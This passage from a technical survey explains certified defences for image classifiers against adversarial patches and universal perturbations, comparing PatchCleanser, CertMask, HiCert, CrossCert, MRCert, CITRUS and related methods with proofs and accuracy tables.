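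For some patch positions, the attacker doesn't need to leave any copy unchanged. A mask hides the patch if it starts no more than 16 pixels before the patch does. The masks are 16/3 pixels apart along one axis and 8 along the other, so normally three mask positions on the first axis and two on the second hide the patch, which gives six masks. But if the patch lines up with the grid, as it does when it starts 8 pixels from the top and left edges, four positions on the first axis and three on the second hide it, which gives 12. If the attacker then changes all the other copies, "dog" appears 12 times and the rule returns "cat".

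These examples don't prove that an attacker can find such a patch for a particular photograph and network. But a certificate requires proof that no such patch exists, and one could still exist even if the network labels the photograph correctly under each mask on its own.

CertMask's four theorems, proved in the appendix to the longer version, establish when a mask hides a patch and how many masks are needed, but not that the rule for choosing a label is correct. The paper also doesn't state the check an image must pass to count as certified. The conference version gives the same rule and figures.

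A different way of counting would not solve the problem either. In the earlier example of the dog and the cat, an attacker can produce the same set of labels from either picture even when six masks hide each patch, so no rule based on those labels alone can always recover the right one.

The 75.5% is probably the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask. Two other results fit this reading. In a test with 3% patches, certified accuracy was 78.6% when each patch was hidden once and 74.0% when different masks hid it six times. Adding masks makes such a check harder to pass. When the researchers instead repeated the original masks six times, the figure was again 78.6%, as expected if the check requires only that every masked copy get the right label.

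If a model labels an image correctly under each mask applied alone, an attack cannot produce the same wrong label under every mask. A defence could therefore raise an alarm whenever the labels disagree, as the detection method Minority Reports does. The PatchCURE paper reports that Minority Reports, with a vision transformer, has a certified detection rate of 74.3% against a 2% patch, close to CertMask's 75.5%. CertMask's figure may well be sound as a guarantee of detection, but not of recovery in PatchCleanser's sense.

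The rule also affects accuracy on clean pictures. When each patch is hidden only once, a label that appears exactly once wins, so one misclassified copy can decide the result even if all the others are classified correctly. This may explain why CertMask's clean accuracy in the 3% test was 82.0% with single coverage and 84.5% with sixfold coverage.

CertMask's claim to be faster is also doubtful, and the CertMask paper gives no running times. CertMask's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But in the 2% test, CertMask needs 1,176 runs of the classifier for every picture, while PatchCleanser usually needs 36 and challenger masking never needs more than 71.

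### The best guarantees in late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a reply to CertMask. Apart from CertMask's figure, the highest certified recovery rate on ImageNet against a 2% patch seems to be 63.1%, which Saha and colleagues achieved by training on worst-case masks. CertMask's appendix lists their method at 64.9%, but Saha and colleagues themselves report 63.1%. By either figure, progress since 2021 has been slow, with a gain of one to three percentage points over the original PatchCleanser.

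Researchers have extended double masking to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* adapts PatchCleanser to classifiers that list several objects in one image. The 2025 paper still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for images with a single label.

Another limitation of PatchCleanser is that it usually can't certify a picture that already contains a patch, even if it recovers the right label. Most pairs of masks leave the patch visible, so the labels disagree and the check fails. An operator knows what share of test images the guarantee covers, but not whether it covers a particular attacked picture. *MRCert* (October 2026) presents the first masking defence that can certify a recovered label in this situation.

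## Guarantees that an attack will be noticed

A defender who gives up on recovering the right label can use a simpler test than PatchCleanser's. Certified detection guarantees that any patch that causes a wrong label also raises an alert. The defender again classifies one masked copy of the picture for each mask in a covering mask set. The defence returns the label of the unmasked picture and raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label.

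### Why one round of masks is enough

The guarantee applies to a clean picture x if the classifier labels it correctly under every single mask:

k(x ⊙ m) = y for every m in M

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to x, and the resulting picture x′ gets a wrong label.

1. At least one mask m hides the patch completely, so x′ ⊙ m is the same picture as x ⊙ m.
2. The classifier therefore gives that masked copy the correct label y.
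3. The unmasked picture x′ has a label other than y.
4. The two labels differ, so the defence raises an alert.

Recovery needs a second round because patched pictures of two different things can produce the same set of labels, as in the example of the dog and the cat. A detector doesn't have to tell the two apart, since it should raise an alert for both.

The condition is also easier to meet than PatchCleanser's, because the classifier has to cope with only one mask at a time.

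### Minority Reports and PatchGuard++

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of guarantee. To protect CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 patch, the defence slides a 7×7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time and classifies all 676 resulting images. Wherever the patch is, the square hides it completely at nine positions, which form a 3×3 block.

Each 3×3 block then votes for a class if the network's average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. The defence raises an alert if the blocks vote for more than one class. Using blocks makes false alarms rarer, because one unlucky position of the grey square can't cause an alert by itself.

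A high threshold also reduces false alarms, but it makes images harder to certify. An image is certified only if every block votes for the correct class, because an attacker could put the patch where a block abstains and leave no vote for that class.

The method is too slow for large images. With a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, it would have to run the network 36,481 times. Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard++ needs less computation because it runs a BagNet once and slides the mask over its features instead of the pixels. It ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold, and it certifies an image only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above the threshold.

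The table shows the trade-off, in per cent, for patches covering 2.4% of each CIFAR-10 image and 2% of each ImageNet image. Clean accuracy here counts an alert on a clean image as an error.

| Defence and threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified detection |
|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports on CIFAR-10, high | 92.4 | 43.8 |
| Minority Reports on CIFAR-10, medium | 90.6 | 62.1 |
| Minority Reports on CIFAR-10, low | 78.8 | 77.6 |
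| PatchGuard++ on ImageNet, 0.8 | 62.9 | 28.0 |
| PatchGuard++ on ImageNet, 0.5 | 60.9 | 39.0 |
| PatchGuard++ on ImageNet, 0.3 | 56.1 | 45.4 |

### PatchCensor and the alerts that clean accuracy can hide

PatchGuard++ still depends on small receptive fields, which limit its accuracy. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) instead uses an ordinary vision transformer, which divides the picture into 16-pixel squares. It hides part of the picture by preventing the rest of the network from drawing information from the squares in that area. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch up to three squares along each axis, so each mask covers three by three squares and can be placed in 144 positions.

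Without extra training, PatchCensor certified 67.2% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Training the network further on partly hidden images raised this to 69.4%.

PatchCensor's reported clean accuracy of 81.8% is the same as the undefended network's, but it doesn't count alerts on clean images as errors. Without the extra training, 73.5% of clean images passed the test, so more than one in four raised an alert. If these alerts counted as errors, as they do for Minority Reports, clean accuracy would be 67.2%. This is the same as the certified accuracy because PatchCensor certifies exactly those clean images that get the correct label and no alert.

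Detection works better than recovery against large patches. Against a patch covering a quarter of the image, the detection method PatchCensor certified 37.1% of ImageNet images, while the recovery method PatchCleanser certified 20.5%. However, at that patch size PatchCensor also raised an alert on 61% of clean images.

### Why 74.3% and 62.1% are not comparable

Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser on ImageNet with the same masks, using a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images for detection, and PatchCleanser certified 62.1% for recovery.

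If an attacker puts a patch on each of 100 typical images, PatchCleanser returns the correct label for at least 62 of them. Minority Reports covers about 74, but guarantees only that a wrong label won't get through without an alert. The attacker may be able to trigger an alert on all 74, which would leave the operator with no label to rely on.

The 74.3% also comes with more false alarms. When Minority Reports was set to a clean accuracy of around 84%, similar to PatchCleanser's, it certified only about 60% of images. Detection therefore had no advantage in certified accuracy unless the operator accepted more false alarms.

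### HiCert and images that are hard to classify

If a masked copy of a clean image gets the wrong label, an attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to give every other copy the same wrong label. If that works, all the labels agree and there is no alert. Images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch are especially exposed. In one test, the usual rule that all labels must agree could certify only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images. PatchCensor has a further gap because it aims to detect only changes of label, so an attacker can leave a wrong label as it is and remove the disagreement that would have caused an alert.

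HiCert, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extends the guarantee to many of these images by using the classifier's confidence. It has a rule for certificates and a rule for alerts, with the same threshold τ:

- HiCert certifies a clean image if every masked copy that gets a wrong label has a confidence below τ.
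- It raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked picture, or has a confidence below τ.

The proof again relies on the masked copy that hides the patch. If that copy gets the correct label, the label differs from the attacker's wrong one and causes an alert. If it gets a wrong label, its confidence must be below τ, which also causes an alert. The attacker can't raise this confidence, because none of the patch is visible in that copy.

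Zhou and colleagues give the example of a German 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads as 100 km/h under some masks. Suppose its confidence in "100" never exceeds 0.6 in those masked copies. An attacker who places the patch where one of these masks covers it may be able to make all the labels agree on "100", but the classifier's confidence is still at most 0.6 on the copy where the patch is covered. This is below a τ of 0.8, so HiCert raises an alert.

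With this threshold and a 2% patch, HiCert certified 82.0% of ImageNet images using a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The classifier's clean accuracy was 82.5%, so almost every correctly classified image got a certificate. ViP, the best earlier detector, had certified 74.6% with a masked autoencoder. HiCert certified 70.1% with an ordinary vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet.

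These certified figures are misleading without the false alarm rate. HiCert can certify an image that raises an alert even without an attack, and with τ at 1 it would certify every image and raise an alert on all of them. The table compares detection rules on the same masked autoencoder. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all clean images, and the last is the percentage of correctly classified clean images that raise an alert.

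| Rule | Correct and certified | Correct, certified and no alert | Wrong and no alert | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 17.2 | 0.7 |
| All labels must agree | 69.3 | 69.3 | 6.6 | 16.0 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 3.7 | 25.6 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 | 48.6 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 0.2 | 83.4 |

With τ at 0.8, HiCert certifies more images than the agreement rule, but it raises an alert on nearly half of the clean images that the classifier gets right. Under HiCert, 42.4% of images get a correct label, a certificate and no alert, compared with 69.3% under the agreement rule. In return, far fewer ordinary mistakes go unnoticed.

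PatchGuard++ and HiCert treat low confidence in opposite ways. With the same threshold, 39.6% of images are correctly classified but have at least one masked copy with low confidence and no confident copy with a wrong label. PatchGuard++ accepts these images without a guarantee, whereas HiCert guarantees detection but raises an alert on all of them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the rules on 500 images with actual patches of three sizes. They optimised the patches against the classifier alone, and counted an attack as successful if any wrong label got through without an alert. On ImageNet, at every patch size, the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of images against the agreement rule and on fewer than a fifth against HiCert. The agreement rule fails to certify about 31% of images against the smallest patch, so most of its uncertified images seem to be vulnerable.

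HiCert still can't certify an image if a mask makes the classifier confidently wrong. For example, when a mask hides the flag in a picture of a flagpole and a church, the classifier labels the picture "church" with 96% confidence.

### CrossCert and guaranteed silence

None of these detectors guarantees that a patched image will get the correct label without an alert. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds this guarantee for some images by running two different recovery defences and comparing their results. It returns the first defence's label and provides two kinds of certificate.

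The stronger kind, unwavering certification, requires both defences to certify the image for recovery with the same label. No patch can then change either label, so a patch can't make the defences disagree. The other kind, which guarantees detection, requires that no patch in a single position could make both defences return the same wrong label. If a patch fools only one defence, or makes them return different wrong labels, their disagreement reveals the attack.

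PatchCleanser needs a small change to work in such a system. The revised version adds second masks to every copy, not just those with a minority label, and raises an alert if no copy passes. For a certified image, the copy whose first mask hides the patch always passes, so an attacker can't force an alert.

CrossCert gave the stronger certificate to up to 44.68% of ImageNet images. For detection alone, it certified 64.8% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, fewer than PatchCensor or ViP did. It is also much slower than other detectors because it runs two recovery defences.

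### Who deals with the alerts

For images without CrossCert's stronger certificate, an attacker may be able to trigger an alert every time. Triggering an alert is usually easier than causing a wrong label, because it takes only one masked copy with a different label. A detector is therefore useful only if a person or another system can take over when it raises an alert.

False alarms create the same need when nobody is attacking. Under the agreement rule in the table, about 24% of all clean images raised an alert. The classifier had mislabelled nearly half of these images, and a person checking them could have corrected the labels. With HiCert at a threshold of 0.8, about 57% of clean images raised an alert, and the classifier had mislabelled fewer than a third of those.

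Certified detection suits a checkpoint where staff would otherwise inspect every item, a use Zhou and colleagues suggest for HiCert. Staff can examine the items that raise an alert and spend less time on the rest. A false alarm leads to one ordinary inspection, and an attacker who forces an alert only draws attention to the item they wanted to hide.

Guaranteed detection is less suited to cars. Xiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues suggest that a car could hand control to the driver after an alert. But on German road signs, PatchCensor raised an alert on 59% of clean images when guarding against a 2% patch, and further training lowered this only to 29%. The system would be little help to a driver who still had to take over at nearly one in three signs.

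Xiang and colleagues say that a classifier that abstains may be unable to do its job in, for example, a fully driverless car, where nobody can take over. A sticker that forces an alert could disrupt such a car without causing a wrong label. The car would need either a guarantee of the correct label or a way to drive safely without one.

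## What the guarantees leave out

A patch certificate usually assumes that the attacker adds one square patch, no larger than the defender expected, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It also assumes that the classifier returns a single label, and researchers compute certified accuracy on test images whose correct labels they know. Relaxing these assumptions usually lowers certified accuracy and can remove the guarantee altogether.

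### Larger patches

PatchCleanser's best-known result, 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, is for a patch covering 2% of the image. Xiang and colleagues also tested other patch sizes with the same vision transformer and 36 masks.

| Share of the picture covered (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 59.0 |
| 8 (64 pixels wide) | 46.1 |
| 25 (112 pixels wide) | 20.5 |

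Clean accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, so an operator who watched only everyday performance would hardly notice the difference.

The larger sizes matter because physical attacks often need them. The printed toaster sticker had to cover about 10% of the picture to work reliably, and at that size PatchCleanser certifies fewer than half of the images. A sticker also fills more of the picture as the camera gets closer, so one that covers 2% from one distance covers about 8% from half that distance. The object behind it looks larger too, which makes it easier to recognise when partly hidden, so the loss may be smaller than the table suggests.

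The proof fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. The masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, and the first two start at pixels 0 and 33. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. The first mask hides pixels 0 to 63 and the second hides pixels 33 to 96, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. One column may be too little to fool the classifier, but the proof requires a mask that covers the whole patch.

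Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. The check depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for 64-pixel patches can still guarantee the correct label on about 46% of images if the real patches are 32 pixels wide, compared with 62% if they had prepared for the right size.

### Other shapes and more than one patch

A certificate for a square covers any shape that fits inside it, as Chiang and colleagues point out, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. The guarantee for a 32-pixel square therefore holds for a round sticker 32 pixels across, but not for a strip 5 pixels high and 100 pixels wide, although the strip has about half as many pixels as the square.

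Xiang and colleagues made masks for six rectangles, instead of one square, to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the picture, or 501 pixels. The rectangles were 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5 pixels (height by width). A patch up to 5 pixels high fits inside the first, however wide it is. A patch 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside the second. The other four cover taller patches in the same way.

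For two patches, the defender uses pairs of masks, so that at least one pair hides both patches. The certificate then requires the model to predict the correct label under every combination of four masks, instead of two for a single patch. With 36 masks, this raises the number of checks from 666 to 66,711.

The table shows certified accuracy in per cent on 500 test images from each collection.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
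|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8 | 82.6 |
| One square, 2% | 63.2 | 91.2 |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8 | 76.6 |

Each ImageNet figure comes from only 500 images and could be off by about four percentage points, but the differences are much larger. Splitting the same number of pixels between two patches lowered the ImageNet figure by 17 points.

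*MRCert* reports that PatchCURE, the faster masking defence, certifies 53.4% of ImageNet images against one 32-pixel patch. The certification condition for two such patches holds for only 15.6% of the images, and PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

Interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of possible values through the network, can handle patches of any shape directly, because the verifier can let any set of pixels vary. Chiang and colleagues trained networks on square patches only, then tested the guarantees for other shapes. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.3% for a square of 25 pixels, 30.1% for a diamond, 29.0% for a straight line and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. Some of the rectangles had slightly more than 25 pixels.

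On handwritten digits, the result for 25-pixel lines was much worse than for squares, at 32.4% compared with 59.7%. Chiang and colleagues attribute such losses to the small overlap between a line and the training squares. A long line may also resemble a pen stroke, which would make it especially harmful on digits. Robustness learned from squares carries over to some shapes, but a defender has to check each one.

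### Pictures without a known label

Certified accuracy is measured on a set of labelled test images, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the label of any individual image after deployment. The guarantee could also cover less than 62% of the images seen after deployment if they are harder than the test images, for instance because the objects are smaller.

The operator could run the check with the classifier's own label instead of the correct one, and a clean picture can pass. But if a patch has changed the label of a picture that PatchCleanser could otherwise certify, the check always fails, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label.

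Voting defences can certify patched pictures, but they are less accurate on clean ones. The voting defence that *MRCert* uses for comparison has 71.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet, about ten percentage points lower than PatchCURE's.

Preparing PatchCleanser for more patches doesn't solve the problem. To certify a picture that already has one patch, the defender has to consider every picture that differs from it by one more patch, and some of these have two patches. If the defence treats every input as already having two patches, it has to allow for still more to certify that input, and so on.

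### How MRCert certifies a patched picture

MRCert avoids this by treating clean and patched pictures differently. It tries four rules in order and returns the label from the first one that applies:

1. If the unmasked picture's label stays the same under every pair of masks, return it. The picture is probably clean.
2. If there is one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, return that label. The picture probably has one patch, which the first mask hides.
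3. If there are two masks after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, return that label. The picture probably has two patches.
4. Otherwise, return the label of the unmasked picture.

A label from rule 1 gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from rule 2 gets one if, for at least one choice of first mask, adding any three more masks doesn't change the label.

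To see why the second certificate is valid, suppose MRCert certifies the label "dog" for a patched picture, with mask A as the first mask. Take any other picture that differs from it only within a patch-sized region, and let mask B hide that region. With A and B in place, both pictures get the label "dog", even after two more masks are added. Rules 1 to 3 test a label under a combination that includes both A and B before accepting it, so they can accept only "dog". If rules 1 and 2 don't accept a label, rule 3 finds A and B, so MRCert never reaches rule 4.

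As with other certificates, the proof also covers the clean original, so MRCert would have returned "dog" for that image too. The classifier may still be wrong about both images. The certificate also assumes that the input has at most one patch, no larger than the defender expected.

The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches of two sizes. The percentages in the table are out of all patched images, except in the last column, which includes only those where the patch had fooled the undefended classifier.

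| Defence and patch width | Correct label | Correct and certified | Correct and certified, classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 67.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 62.4 | 44.2 | 35.1 |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 49.0 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often than MRCert, but it could not certify any picture on which the attack had worked. MRCert certified about half of its correct labels at the larger patch size.

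For a 32-pixel patch, MRCert also certified fewer clean ImageNet images than PatchCURE (39.5% compared with 53.4%), although their clean accuracy was almost the same (81.3% and 81.4%). Because MRCert leaves most clean images uncertified, a missing certificate is little evidence of an attack.

An attacker could also design a patch to stop the defence from certifying an image, instead of causing a wrong label. Whatever the patch contains, MRCert guarantees both a certificate and the correct label for only 15.6% of images with a 32-pixel patch and 38.7% with a 16-pixel patch. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

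### Several labels, ranked lists and detection

For pictures that contain several objects, *PatchDEMUX* treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with PatchCleanser. On COCO, which has 80 classes, its average precision was 85.3% on clean pictures and at least 44.9% under any attack with a patch covering 2% of the picture. Many objects in COCO are small, so PatchCleanser's masks can easily hide them.

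Part of that guarantee holds because one patch can't be in two places at once. Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and PatchCleanser can't certify any of the three. If the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people only to one near the top, a single patch can hide at most two of the three classes. Checking each patch position this way raised the guaranteed average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

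Some systems, such as a shopping app that suggests several products for a photo, return a ranked list. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* introduces CostCert for these systems, which guarantees that the correct label stays among the top k. CostCert uses votes from narrow bands, as de-randomized smoothing does, but counts the attacker's votes more carefully.

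In one of the paper's examples, 9 bands vote "panda", 4 vote "dog" and 4 vote "cat". The patch touches three of the "panda" bands, leaving 6 "panda" votes that the attacker can't change. Older methods compare the labels in pairs. Either "dog" or "cat" could reach 7 with three extra votes, so these methods can't guarantee that "panda" stays in the top two. But the attacker has only three votes in total, and raising both rivals to 6 would take four, so "panda" does stay in the top two.

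On ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the image, CostCert guaranteed that the correct label was among the top five for 66.4% of images. Comparing labels in pairs, with the same votes, guaranteed this for 52.1%. For the top label alone, both methods certified 41.0% of images.

PatchCleanser's proof doesn't extend to ranked lists, because it requires the classifier to rank the correct label first on every masked copy of an image. But PatchCleanser guarantees the correct label on 62.1% of images, so a list that started with its label would contain the correct answer at least that often. CostCert's top-five guarantee covers only about four percentage points more.

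Certified defences also exist for object detection and for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. *PatchDEMUX* notes that certified robustness is harder to define for these tasks. A detector may find the right object but draw the box slightly out of place, so the defender must decide how much error the guarantee allows. In segmentation, some pixels may keep the correct class while others lose it. Percentages for these tasks therefore depend on the definition and cannot be compared with certified accuracy for classifiers.

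### Certificates against universal perturbations

A patch certificate gives no guarantee against a universal perturbation. PatchCleanser's proof requires a mask that hides every changed pixel, but a universal perturbation can change the whole image. Even two masks leave about 84% of the image exposed, and a mask large enough to hide every change would leave nothing to classify.

A certificate against universal perturbations has to assume a limit on the strength of the change instead of its area. Interval bound propagation, for example, can prove that no change of up to a given L-infinity size alters an image's label. Such a proof also covers every universal perturbation within that limit, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound on accuracy under any such perturbation. The true accuracy can be much higher than this bound, because a classifier may fail on each image under a different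 change and still resist any single change applied to all of them.

Xu and Singh therefore used a verifier that considers five images together. For each group of five, it computes a lower bound on how many the classifier would still label correctly under the worst shared perturbation. They average these bounds over the test set. The average is a valid lower bound for the whole test set, but still a cautious one, because it allows the attacker a different perturbation for each group.

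They also developed CITRUS, a training method that makes networks easier to certify in this way. For each small batch, it does the following:

1. Compute a damaging perturbation for each image.
2. Add each perturbation to every *other* image in the batch.
3. Let the pixel values of each result vary within a small range, and use interval bound propagation to compute the worst-case loss over that range.
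4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the total loss.

CITRUS leaves out each image's own perturbation because one that fools only a single image is a weak universal attack. Xu and Singh found that these perturbations would otherwise dominate the loss, and that defending against them greatly reduces clean accuracy. The small ranges in step 3 don't cover every allowed perturbation, so training alone does not prove robustness, and the certificates come from the separate verifier.

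The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with an L-infinity limit of 8 levels out of 255. SABR is an earlier method that trains the network on a small range around each image's own worst perturbation.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy under a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent attacks | 87.3 | 0.0 |
| Interval bound propagation | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| SABR | 52.4 | 41.6 |
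| CITRUS | 63.1 | 39.9 |
| CITRUS, including each image's own perturbation | 50.2 | 40.1 |

CITRUS has clean accuracy more than ten percentage points higher than SABR's, but slightly lower certified accuracy. The 0.0% for ordinary adversarial training measures only what the verifier could prove, and these networks resist actual universal attacks quite well. With a limit of 2 levels, CITRUS reached 83.5% clean and 67.0% certified accuracy.

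These guarantees still cover smaller images and smaller perturbations than those used in demonstrated attacks. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, CITRUS certified 26.3% of images against perturbations of up to 1 level, and its clean accuracy was only 35.6%. The universal perturbations of 2016 worked on the full ImageNet with a limit of 10 levels.
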